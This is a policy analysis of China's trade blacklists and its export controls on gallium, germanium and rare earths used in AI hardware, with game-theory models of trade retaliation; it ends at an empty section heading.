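The control list is the closest match to the US Entity List. Both deny goods to named foreign parties and can apply to sales between two other countries. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) finds that China's rules resemble the US rules on foreign products that contain American parts, and roughly parallel the foreign direct product rule. The watchlist resembles the Unverified List, a smaller American list that BIS uses for buyers it has been unable to check.

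A listing on China's control list covers fewer goods than one on the American Entity List. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the American rules have a residual category covering nearly all commercial products, while China's dual-use rules have nothing so broad. A company on the control list can still buy ordinary Chinese office equipment, while a company on the Entity List usually needs a licence for American office equipment.

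Clifford Chance's *China Introduces Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021) compares the countermeasure list to a different American list, the main sanctions list that the Treasury uses to freeze assets. The 2021 rules are closer to the EU's blocking statute of 1996, a response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya.

Of China's blacklists, the unreliable entity list has the least in common with the US Entity List, though it is the one people most often call a copy. BIS lists companies to stop them from getting American goods, whereas MOFCOM can list a company for refusing to sell its own goods to a Chinese customer, and can then shut it out of the Chinese market. The closest American parallel is the law that penalises US companies for joining foreign boycotts.

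Companies have weak appeal rights in both China and the United States, and neither government has to hear a company before listing it. In 2022 a US appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, and held that export control law rules out most ordinary challenges to such decisions.

The American Entity List is more than 20 times as long as China's control list and watchlist combined, by Albertson and colleagues' count. The gap may be closing. China's two lists more than tripled in the first half of 2026, while Koren, in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, describes a sharp slowdown in American listings after the two governments reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025.

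Chinese officials and scholars describe these laws as defensive. Huang and Tang wrote in 2021 that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law would not be used if other countries did not sanction Chinese citizens and companies. That was a reasonable reading of the law at the time, but it fits the 2025 implementing rules less well. Under those rules, harm to China's development interests can be enough to use the law, even without a foreign sanction.

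### TechInsights

TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. In September 2023 it found an unexpectedly advanced SMIC processor inside a new Huawei phone. In October 2024 it found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the part, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. TechInsights later took apart a newer accelerator, the Ascend 910C. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) credits the company with exposing Huawei's reliance on foreign chips after years of effort to replace American ones.

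MOFCOM added TechInsights and its branches to the unreliable entity list on 9 October 2025, soon after the 910C report, as MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) noted. Most of the 14 entities it named that day were in defence or anti-drone technology, including BAE Systems and AeroVironment, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted order adding 14 foreign entities* (2025) also lists Recorded Future, an American firm that sells intelligence about cyber threats.

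A MOFCOM spokesperson gave three reasons: the companies had engaged in military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, made "egregious statements concerning China" and "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". The spokesperson did not say which of these applied to TechInsights, or identify any report. The third seems the most relevant, given what happened to Sophgo.

The listing bars TechInsights from trade with China and from new investment there. It also bars people and organisations in China from dealing or cooperating with the company, particularly by sending it data or sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). The list's 2020 provisions allow "other necessary measures" but do not mention data. MOFCOM also cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, whose 2025 implementing rules do mention it. The suspension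 that China extended in November 2026 covers 11 American firms listed in April 2025, so it does not apply to TechInsights.

Beijing has a serious argument here. TechInsights' work helped lead to an American listing and the loss of a supplier, so from China's point of view the company was gathering evidence for a foreign government's sanctions. Governments also commonly restrict sensitive technical information from reaching parties they distrust. The Entity List, for example, restricts the export of American technical information to listed companies.

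However, chip companies routinely take apart their competitors' products, and the MOFCOM spokesperson did not claim that TechInsights had made any errors. If an accurate report counts as helping to suppress Chinese companies because a foreign government may act on it, an academic laboratory or an auditor could be listed too. The charge of making "egregious statements" is even vaguer.

The listing cannot stop TechInsights from publishing, but it can make Huawei's chips harder for the firm to analyse. Huawei sells most of its AI accelerators in China, where nobody may now legally supply TechInsights with one. Other laboratories with Chinese customers also have a reason to avoid analysing Huawei's chips. This matters for arms control as well as trade, because an inspector checking whether a chip matched its maker's description would need many of the skills these laboratories use.

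### Micron, Nvidia and Qualcomm

China has pressured the largest American chip companies mainly through its ordinary regulators. By the end of 2025 it had targeted Micron, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but MOFCOM had not put any of them on the unreliable entity list.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, opened a review of Micron's products in March 2023. In May it said the products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical information infrastructure, such as telecoms networks and government data centres, to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. Because the review followed American controls on Chinese chipmakers, many observers saw it as retaliation. Micron was also easy to replace, since Samsung and SK Hynix sold the same kinds of memory. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server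 chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered from the ban.

The case against Nvidia concerns its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. China's market regulator approved the deal in 2020 on several conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying the Chinese market on fair terms. The United States later banned sales of Nvidia's best accelerators to China, which made that condition difficult to meet. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after a large round of American export controls. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law and the conditions of the approval, but it imposed no penalty and continued the investigation. The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's sales in the previous year.

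The Qualcomm case began on 10 October 2025, the day after MOFCOM listed TechInsights. The regulator said Qualcomm had completed its purchase of Autotalks, another Israeli chip company, without the required notification. The timing suggests a countermeasure, but the legal complaint is ordinary, and China had already fined Qualcomm $975 million in an antitrust case in 2015, long before the present dispute over chips. The case may have legal merit even if officials chose when to open it for strategic reasons.

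In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including the antitrust cases. Washington was able to negotiate over these investigations, which suggests that both governments saw them as more than routine law enforcement.

### How much the listings hurt

Many analysts regard China's listings as largely symbolic. Lockheed Martin, for example, never had military sales to China, and US law already bars it from selling weapons there. When China's finance ministry banned government purchases from 46 American companies in June 2026, Squire Patton Boggs found that most of them were already under Chinese restrictions and that the large defence contractors had almost no Chinese government business to lose. Debevoise describes the unreliable entity list and the countermeasure list as relatively rarely used,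 and MOFCOM describes its use of the unreliable entity list as prudent and limited to "a very small number of foreign entities".

The view is much less convincing for companies that buy from China. After the foreign ministry sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, in October 2024, the company lost its main source of batteries and had to ration batteries to customers for months. Some listed companies also depend on sales to China. In March 2025 MOFCOM barred Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China, where it had an established business.

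MOFCOM has aimed its newer listings more carefully at such weaknesses. The ten companies it put on the control list in June 2026 included several drone makers, as well as MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two companies at the centre of Washington's effort to rebuild an American rare-earth industry. Squire Patton Boggs argues that China chose sectors where it has the stronger position in the supply chain and where its own exporters would lose little. The same reasoning may explain why MOFCOM had not listed Nvidia or Qualcomm by the end of 2025. Chinese companies still wanted their chips, so a full trade ban would have hurt China too, whereas regulators could open an antitrust case and later drop it without interrupting supplies.

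## China's export curbs on gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's mineral export curbs apply to materials, so a foreign manufacturer can lose its supply without appearing on a Chinese blacklist. Since 2023 MOFCOM has introduced export licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and seven of the 17 rare earths, and for about a year it banned sales of the first three to the United States. The world uses far less of these materials than of steel or copper, but chipmakers would struggle without some of them, and few refineries outside China can supply them.

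### What the minerals do in AI hardware

An AI processor is mostly silicon and metal wiring. The controlled minerals matter more in the machines that make the processor and in the equipment that powers it and connects it to other processors.

Chip plants etch circuits with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the inside of the etching machine. Loose particles can land on a wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium compounds. Plants have to replace these parts as the coatings wear out.

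Dysprosium and terbium help magnets stay strong at high temperatures. According to Geopolitechs, lithography machines use such magnets, and so do ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Some chipmaking machines also contain samarium-cobalt magnets. Magnets last for years, so a magnet shortage would mainly delay new machines, whereas a yttrium shortage could slow plants that are already running.

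Gallium and germanium matter most in the equipment around the processor. Data centres send much of their traffic as light. Gallium arsenide lasers produce the light for many short links, germanium in the glass core of optical fibre helps carry it, and germanium detectors in some receivers turn it back into electrical signals. Gallium nitride is useful in server power supplies because it handles power efficiently. Chipmakers also put small amounts of germanium into advanced transistors.

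| Material | Uses in AI hardware | Important uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, power supplies | Phones, chargers, radar, satellites |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, light detectors, some transistors | Night-vision lenses, satellite solar cells |
| Antimony | Flame retardants in circuit boards and cables | Ammunition, car batteries |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside etching machines | Coatings on jet-engine and power-turbine blades |
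| Dysprosium and terbium | Magnets in chipmaking machines | Electric-car motors, weapons |
| Samarium | Magnets in some chipmaking machines | Missiles, aircraft |

Gadolinium, lutetium and scandium, the other rare earths that China has controlled since April 2025, have smaller roles in AI hardware. Hospitals use gadolinium and lutetium in medical imaging, and manufacturers add scandium to light alloys.

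The magnet shortage affected carmakers first. A car contains dozens of small magnets, and a missing one can stop an assembly line. S&P Global's *Trump-Xi summit to tackle China's rare earth dominance* (2026) reports that the curbs forced car plants in the United States and Europe to shut. Arms makers need smaller amounts, but Chinese rules specifically provide for refusing them. AI hardware is less exposed than cars or weapons, except to shortages of yttrium, which chip plants and jet engine makers compete for.

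### The curbs from 2023 to 2025

MOFCOM announced the first licence requirements in July 2023, covering exports of gallium, germanium and several of their compounds to every country. Chinese officials argued that both metals have obvious military as well as civilian uses and that controlling such goods is normal international practice, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (*价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国*, 2026). MOFCOM added antimony in September 2024.

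China announced its ban on sales to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The first clause forbids exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes a second clause that bars, in principle, all dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and requires stricter checks on graphite. In the notice, China also threatened anyone in a third country who passed the goods on to American buyers. China has suspended the second clause until 27 January 2027, but the first clause remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

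In February 2025 MOFCOM began requiring export licences for several more materials, including indium phosphide, which manufacturers use to make lasers for longer optical links. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the ministry added samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with many magnets and alloys that contain them. These licence requirements also apply worldwide, and China has never suspended them. They caused most of the rare-earth shortages of 2025 and 2026.

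The October 2025 package went much further. It added five more rare earths, including erbium, which amplifies light in long-distance fibre. It also covered refining equipment, industrial diamonds, advanced batteries and the know-how for making magnets. Chinese citizens would need permission to help a foreign rare-earth mine or refinery. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) notes that joint research and even hiring could count as a technology export. These provisions would make it harder for other countries to learn refining from China, which has the most experience.

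Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) objects that the package covered a wide range of commercial goods without regard to their security uses. MOFCOM answered that foreign companies had been processing Chinese rare earths and passing them on to military users. China suspended the package in November 2025, after the truce in Busan. The suspension currently runs until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

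### Getting a licence

The exporter in China normally applies for the licence, but much of the information has to come from the foreign buyer. For gallium and germanium, MOFCOM asks for the contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents that identify the end user and the intended use. It has 45 working days to decide, but must refer cases with a major effect on national security to the State Council.

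The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that companies seeking rare earths and magnets had to give Chinese officials production details and confidential customer lists. MOFCOM has a good reason to ask, because a magnet maker may sell to both a carmaker and a missile factory, and the ministry cannot tell which will get the magnets unless it knows the customers. But Beijing also learns which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials, which is useful when choosing its next curb.

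The Star's *Trump, Xi weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reports that China says it approves eligible requests, but that an American official still described shortages as a problem and the White House had stepped in to secure approvals. In October 2026 China and the EU reached an understanding on a "green channel" for rare earths and magnets. Some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear the buyer will resell to a restricted user, according to Wang Runlian's Guancha article *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026). American suppliers showed similar caution when they dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed.

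Under the new rare-earth rules in the October 2025 package, officials would in principle refuse licence applications if the buyer was a foreign military, a company on China's control list or watchlist, or a subsidiary at least half owned by such a company. They would decide case by case when the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with at least 256 layers, for making the equipment and materials those chips require, or for AI research with potential military uses.

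Leading AI accelerators are all made on processes well below 14 nanometres, so a foundry that makes them would have had to justify each request for a covered material to MOFCOM. The layer count describes flash storage and fits HBM poorly. King & Wood Mallesons says the technical limits nearly match those in American chip controls, and calls the clause a reciprocal countermeasure that uses China's strength in rare earths against its competitors' strength in chips.

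### The 0.1% rule

In the package, China also claimed authority over goods made outside its borders. From December 2025, a German company, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products to a third country if they contained enough Chinese rare earths. The products were magnets, some sputtering targets (the discs from which chipmakers deposit thin metal films), and parts and assemblies containing either.

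"Enough" meant 0.1% of the product's value. If r is the value of the listed Chinese rare earths in a product and V is the value of the product, the exporter needed a licence when

r / V ≥ 0.001.

For a listed magnet assembly priced at $40,000, the threshold is $40, or 0.1% of the price. The exporter needs a licence if the assembly contains $60 of Chinese rare earths (0.15%), but not if it contains $30 (0.075%).

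The threshold would have been harder to apply in real cases. Mayer Brown reads it as applying to each independently usable item, so a toolmaker might not escape it by building the assembly into a $10 million machine, where $60 of rare earths is only 0.0006% of the value. By November 2026 dysprosium cost about 20 times as much abroad as in China. Dysprosium worth $3 at the Chinese price would cost $60 abroad, so the same assembly could fall above or below the threshold depending on which price the exporter used. A separate test with no threshold covered listed products made abroad with Chinese technology for refining rare earths or making magnets, so even the assembly with $30 of rare earths might have needed a licence.

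The American export rules contain a similar test, the *de minimis* rule, for foreign goods with American parts, but its thresholds are much higher.

| Rule | Share that brings a foreign product under control | For a $40,000 product |
|---|---|---|
| China, October 2025 (suspended) | 0.1% or more | $40 or more |
| United States, most destinations, including China | Over 25% | Over $10,000 |
| United States, a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran | Over 10% | Over $4,000 |
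| United States, some sensitive goods | Any amount | Any amount |

The usual American threshold is 250 times the Chinese one, and it counts only American content that would need a licence for that destination. But comparing thresholds understates the reach of the American system. The American test can apply to almost any kind of product, while China's covered a short list. BIS also sets no minimum for certain chipmaking equipment, and its foreign direct product rules, like China's technology test, apply regardless of value.

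The threshold is also low because rare earths are cheap. They make up so little of the price of a magnet assembly that a 25% threshold would catch hardly any assemblies. At 0.1%, however, nearly every manufacturer of a listed product would have had to trace the origin of materials worth a few dollars through several layers of suppliers, if only to prove that it needed no licence.

### What happened to shipments

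China's total rare-earth exports give little sign of a crisis. *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026) reports customs figures showing that the tonnage of rare-earth ore and metals fell only 6.4% in the first half of the year while their value rose 61.1%, which means the average price per tonne rose about 72%. These totals combine controlled rare earths with cheap, plentiful ones that buyers can import without a licence, so they don't show how exports of the scarce ones changed.

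The same licensing system can loosen for one country while it tightens for another, as China's exports of yttrium oxide show. Sputnik's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026), which relays a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency, puts China's worldwide exports at 934 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, down 26% from a year earlier. Exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes to 18, so exports to everyone else must have more than doubled, from roughly 375 tonnes to 916. Part of that increase was a recovery from 2025, when the trade conflict had almost stopped sales to the United States. China tightened its controls on Japan in January 2026 after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, and says it wants to prevent Japan's "remilitarisation".

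For gallium, the licence requirement seems to have mattered more than the ban. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026) reports that Chinese export data show no gallium metal going to the United States after June 2023, a year and a half before the ban. China suspended the ban in November 2025 but did not approve the first shipment, of less than one tonne, until about a year later, around the time Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Exports to other countries fell from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026. Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026) reports that Japan received none for four months.

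American data centres did not run out of gallium in those years because other countries still supplied the metal and products made from it. The United States bought more gallium from Canada and Japan, which mostly recycle it from scrap. Some Chinese material also seems to have reached American buyers through third countries. Reuters found in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Both countries mine little antimony and had become leading buyers of China's.

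There is weaker evidence that Chinese yttrium reaches Japan through other countries. Japan imported 294 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, of which only 18 tonnes came from China, according to Chinese figures. Japan turned to South Korea and other suppliers, and China's exports to South Korea rose in the same period. Some of that yttrium may have gone on to Japan, but Korean companies also had good reason to stockpile it, and customs totals can't distinguish between the two.

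### What happened to prices

The gap between a material's price in China and its price abroad roughly measures how tightly the controls restrict exports, because traders who could move the material freely would buy it in China and sell it abroad, soon closing any large gap. Wang cites Argus, a price-reporting company, which in November 2026 put yttrium oxide at about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China, a ratio of roughly 125 to one. The foreign price was about 20 times the Chinese price for dysprosium, 12 times for gallium and 8 times for terbium.

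Quotations in such a small market may reflect only a few purchases by desperate buyers, but customs records show what importers paid. Japan's average import price for yttrium oxide in September 2026 was 64 times that of a year earlier, so the shortage was real even if few buyers paid the highest quoted price. Magnet prices rose far less because the rare earths are only part of a magnet's cost. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a research firm cited in *China’s grip on rare earths remains tight amid Xi-Trump showdown*, found that manufacturers were paying 1.5 to three times as much for magnets as before the controls.

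Factories in China also have a price advantage. A Chinese company that coats parts for etching machines pays a small fraction of what its Japanese competitor pays for yttrium, and the competitor may be unable to buy any. The curbs therefore work like a subsidy to Chinese manufacturers, though China may not have intended this effect.

### How much damage the curbs have done

In late 2024, Nassar and colleagues at the US Geological Survey published *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions on the U.S. Economy*. They modelled a complete halt to Chinese exports of both metals and estimated that it would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01%. They expected the price of gallium to rise by more than 150% and that of germanium by 26%.

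Actual prices rose much more than the model predicted. By September 2026, gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much outside China as when the controls began, according to Guancha, although China had never stopped all exports. The model may have overestimated how easily buyers would find other sources, and growing demand from AI and fibre networks also pushed prices up. Large GDP losses begin only when a factory cannot get the material at all, so the higher prices do not mean that GDP fell by several times the estimate.

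Two North American coating companies told Reuters in early 2026 that a shortage of the rare earth yttrium had forced them to pause some production. One kept its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers and turned smaller buyers away. In May Reuters reported that a large American company with military and civilian business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get Chinese licences. Chipmaking has held up better so far. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in the autumn that its production was unaffected, but large customers like Kioxia tend to hold stocks, which only delay a shortage.

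In June 2025 the American Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed companies hit by the rare-earth controls, and about three-quarters said their stocks would run out within three months. Far fewer factories closed that summer than those answers suggested, partly because China began to issue more licences. When the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed its members later that year, about a third said they were looking for suppliers outside China. Companies in trouble have more reason to answer such surveys and to sound alarmed, so the results are better evidence of businesses' fears than of their actual losses.

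### How long the leverage lasts

Three years of high gallium and germanium prices have led to many announcements of new production but little additional metal. S&P Global expected producers outside China to be able to supply about 20 tonnes of gallium by the end of 2026, some 678 tonnes less than buyers outside China needed. For germanium, it expected output of 31 tonnes and a shortfall of 177 tonnes.

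The forecasts for 2030 are better, but they depend on projects finishing on time. If all eight announced gallium projects succeed, supply outside China would reach 386 tonnes. But demand is growing by about 12% a year, so buyers outside China would still need Chinese producers for about 65% of their gallium. New germanium refineries could meet about 48% of demand outside China. Jack Bedder, who founded the consultancy Project Blue, thinks buyers could greatly reduce their dependence within five years, but he considers a complete break much less realistic.

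One of the more advanced projects is in Greece. The industrial group Metlen plans to start producing gallium there in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, which it says would cover Europe's current needs, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). European customers have been slow to sign long-term contracts. Semiconductor Today's *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* reports that an American technology company has already bought about a quarter of the planned output. Buyers that need only a few tonnes and can pay almost any price may be free of Chinese leverage years before carmakers are.

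Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and yttrium will take longer to source outside China because they are difficult to separate from one another. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to do this. Lynas, an Australian company, plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia in 2028, and the French company Solvay expects its first raw material from Brazil the same year. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026, mainly for customers to test. In *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, Gleason (2026) expects the United States to depend on Chinese rare earths well into the 2030s.

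Redesigning products to avoid a material is also slow. An executive at Edmund Optics, an American lens maker, told Reuters that germanium has no one-for-one substitute, so a company that switches to another material has to redesign its product.

China can also affect how fast its competitors grow, because new refineries need high prices to repay their investors and Chinese export restrictions keep prices high abroad. If Beijing issued export licences freely, prices would drop and some of the new plants would lose money. S&P Global analyst Nick Trickett said that easier Chinese exports would undermine the economics of American projects but not stop them, provided that guaranteed minimum prices stayed in place (S&P Global, 2026). USA Rare Earth has such a guarantee for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium from its Brazilian mine, but none for yttrium, the rare earth that chip plants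 are shortest of.

By the time foreign yttrium arrives in quantity, some of China's leverage may have moved to a later stage of production. Wang notes that yttrium oxide needs an export licence but some finished yttrium coating powders do not. A foreign toolmaker that cannot get the oxide can therefore buy the powder from a Chinese company or have its parts coated in China. Chinese suppliers first have to pass the toolmakers' long quality tests. Those that pass during the shortage may keep the business after it ends, and China could later require export licences for the powders too.

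## What makes a measure retaliation, and when retaliation spirals

A measure is retaliation if a government took it because of the other side's earlier measure and would not otherwise have taken it then. In December 2024, China banned gallium sales to the United States one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The timing suggests retaliation but cannot establish it by itself.

A measure can be retaliatory in its timing alone. Suppose a ministry plans to introduce a licence rule in June but brings it forward to March because a rival has just blacklisted some of its country's companies. The early start is retaliation, but the blacklist caused only three extra months of restriction, because the rule would have taken effect in June anyway.

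Governments also restrict trade to create bargaining chips, which they can give up in later talks. A government that expects negotiations in the autumn can announce a new control in the summer even if the other side has done nothing to provoke it. A measure can be both retaliation and a bargaining chip, because a government can retaliate and later trade the measure away.

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally break one of a state's obligations, such as a treaty commitment, but that the law excuses because it responds to another state's breach. Chatham House describes injured states' right to take countermeasures as generally accepted custom. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the injured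 state must normally first ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, and it must end its countermeasures once the other state complies.

In international law, retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. A United Nations commentary gives embargoes as an example and says the motive doesn't matter. Many blacklistings are probably retorsion unless they break trade commitments, and governments disagree about how much those commitments let them do in the name of national security. China's countermeasure list uses the word "countermeasure" more loosely than international law does, since Beijing can add a party without proving to any court that someone broke international law.

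### Four tests

Nobody outside a government can observe what it would have done without the provocation, so the evidence that a measure is retaliation is usually indirect. Timing is the easiest to check. If a government announces a control within days of a rival's listing, and nothing else explains the date, the control was probably retaliation. But complicated rules take months to draft, so if one appears that quickly, officials must have written it in advance. They may have written it to have a response ready, or for an unrelated reason and then waited for a convenient moment to announce it.

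Officials sometimes say outright that a measure responds to a foreign one, but they also have reasons to mislead. A government that wants to deter further listings has reason to present a measure it had already planned as a reprisal. If it relies on a national-security exception in trade law, it may instead benefit from describing a reprisal as an ordinary export control.

Proportion is another clue, because a response about as large as the original measure looks more like retaliation than one that is far larger or smaller. But size is hard to compare, since it could mean the number of companies affected, the sales lost, or the damage to factories that cannot get a cheap input. The last test is whether the government lifts its measure when the other side lifts the one that triggered it. This evidence arrives late, and it doesn't distinguish retaliation from a measure adopted as a bargaining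 chip, which a government would also lift in exchange.

The tests can give conflicting results, as this invented case shows. On 1 March country A blacklists 12 chip companies in country B, which ends $900 million of yearly sales to them. On 4 March B starts to require export licences for a metal that A's laser makers need. The three-day gap suggests retaliation, but B's trade ministry cites the metal's military uses and never mentions the blacklist. The response looks tiny if measured by A's imports of the metal, which are only $15 million a year, but roughly equal to the blacklist if measured by the $1 billion in sales that the laser makers would lose without the metal. In November A removes the 12 companies from its blacklist. B keeps the licence requirement but begins to approve nearly every application.

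Suppose a researcher finds that B published a draft of the rule the previous summer, with a planned start of 1 June. The draft should outweigh all four tests, because it is direct evidence that B had already planned the rule and at most brought it forward by three months. The refusals between March and November could still have been retaliation, since a government can enforce an old rule more harshly in response to a new provocation.

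### How the threat of retaliation can keep both sides restrained

Governments often defend retaliation as a deterrent, arguing that a rival that expects retaliation has less reason to restrict trade. Game theorists study this idea with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two governments, A and B, choose at the same time whether to hold back or restrict. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. Payoffs measure how much each government values an outcome, not money.

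| | B holds back | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A restricts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each government does better by restricting, whatever the other does. Both therefore restrict and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Repeating the game can change this if they care enough about later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues.

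Suppose A holds back until B restricts once, and then restricts forever. If B always holds back, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If B restricts, it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Permanent punishment leaves no way back to cooperation. Tit-for-tat does: a government using it holds back in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. This strategy became famous in the 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But B can exploit its short memory by restricting in every other round, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Holding back is at least as good when

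3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

At δ = 0.6, for example, holding back is worth 7.5 to B and alternating is worth about 7.8, so tit-for-tat would not deter B, though permanent punishment still would.

Both results assume that neither side knows when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. A trade truce with a set expiry date doesn't create a last round if the governments can renew it. But a government that expects the other to let the truce lapse has less reason to hold back as the date approaches.

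### Errors, feuds and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat works badly when governments make mistakes. Suppose governments A and B are both holding back and B restricts by accident. A retaliates in the next round, while B copies A's earlier restraint and holds back. B then retaliates against A's restriction, and the two take turns restricting until another mistake occurs. That mistake is equally likely to return both to restraint or to make both restrict at once.

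In the long run the pair spends a quarter of the rounds at peace, half taking turns restricting each other, and a quarter with both restricting. Each government's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, instead of the 3 it would get from lasting peace. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two governments that chose by tossing coins would do equally well. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because it lengthens the feuds as well as the peace. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even a tiny error rate lowers the average this far.

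Molander's remedy is to let some restrictions pass. Suppose A forgives a share q of them. If B restricts once and then holds back again, it gains 2 at first, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round A answers with probability 1 − q, which costs B 3. For governments that value the future as much as the present, the restriction brings no gain as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

A can therefore forgive up to one restriction in three without inviting abuse. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula yields one third.) If both sides forgive at that rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one side forgives. Less patient governments can forgive less often: with a discount factor of δ, the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3.

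*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes a computer experiment in which 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat competed over many generations. The near-copy eventually declined, and a more generous version of tit-for-tat replaced all the others. But *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that others can exploit forgiveness when cooperation is not valuable enough. In another tournament, where each move had a 10% chance of being altered, tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21. One of the programs that beat it retaliated only after two restrictions in a row, and others estimated how responsive their opponent had been.

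In a feud of this kind, each response only matches the harm done by the last. It becomes a spiral if the restrictions grow, which can happen when each government underestimates the harm its own measures do. If each means to match the other but answers with 1.2 times the harm it received, the tenth response does about six times as much harm as the original measure. If each answers with 0.8 times the harm, the tenth does about a tenth as much. A fairly small error of judgement, repeated each round, may therefore determine whether retaliation spirals or fades.

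### Where the game fits poorly

The game treats each country as one player. In Washington, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and Congress can all restrict Chinese companies, and in Beijing several ministries and regulators can restrict American ones. An agency working to its own schedule can break a truce that the country's leaders meant to keep. To the other side this looks like a deliberate attack, so poor coordination has much the same effect as players' errors in the game. That is a reason to forgive, but a government can also blame a careless agency for a restriction that its leaders intended.

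Tit-for-tat also requires each side to recognise when a response is equal to the measure that prompted it. Governments have no agreed way to compare the blacklisting of 12 chip designers with a licence requirement for yttrium, so each can sincerely believe that the other's measure was harsher.

Companies also change the payoffs by building up stocks, finding new suppliers and dropping customers that might be listed next. When American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, they made its measures harsher than the published rules. A government that retaliates for the total damage may think its response is proportionate, while the other side compares the published rules and sees an escalation.

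Finally, the payoffs change over time. Permanent punishment deters when δ, the weight a government puts on later rounds, is at least 2/(5 − P), where P is the payoff when both sides restrict. If both countries find substitutes for what they used to buy from each other, mutual restriction hurts less and P rises. An increase in P from 1 to 2 raises the required δ from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. A government that expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive may also have a low δ. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to predict an actual exchange.

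### Spirals and deterrence

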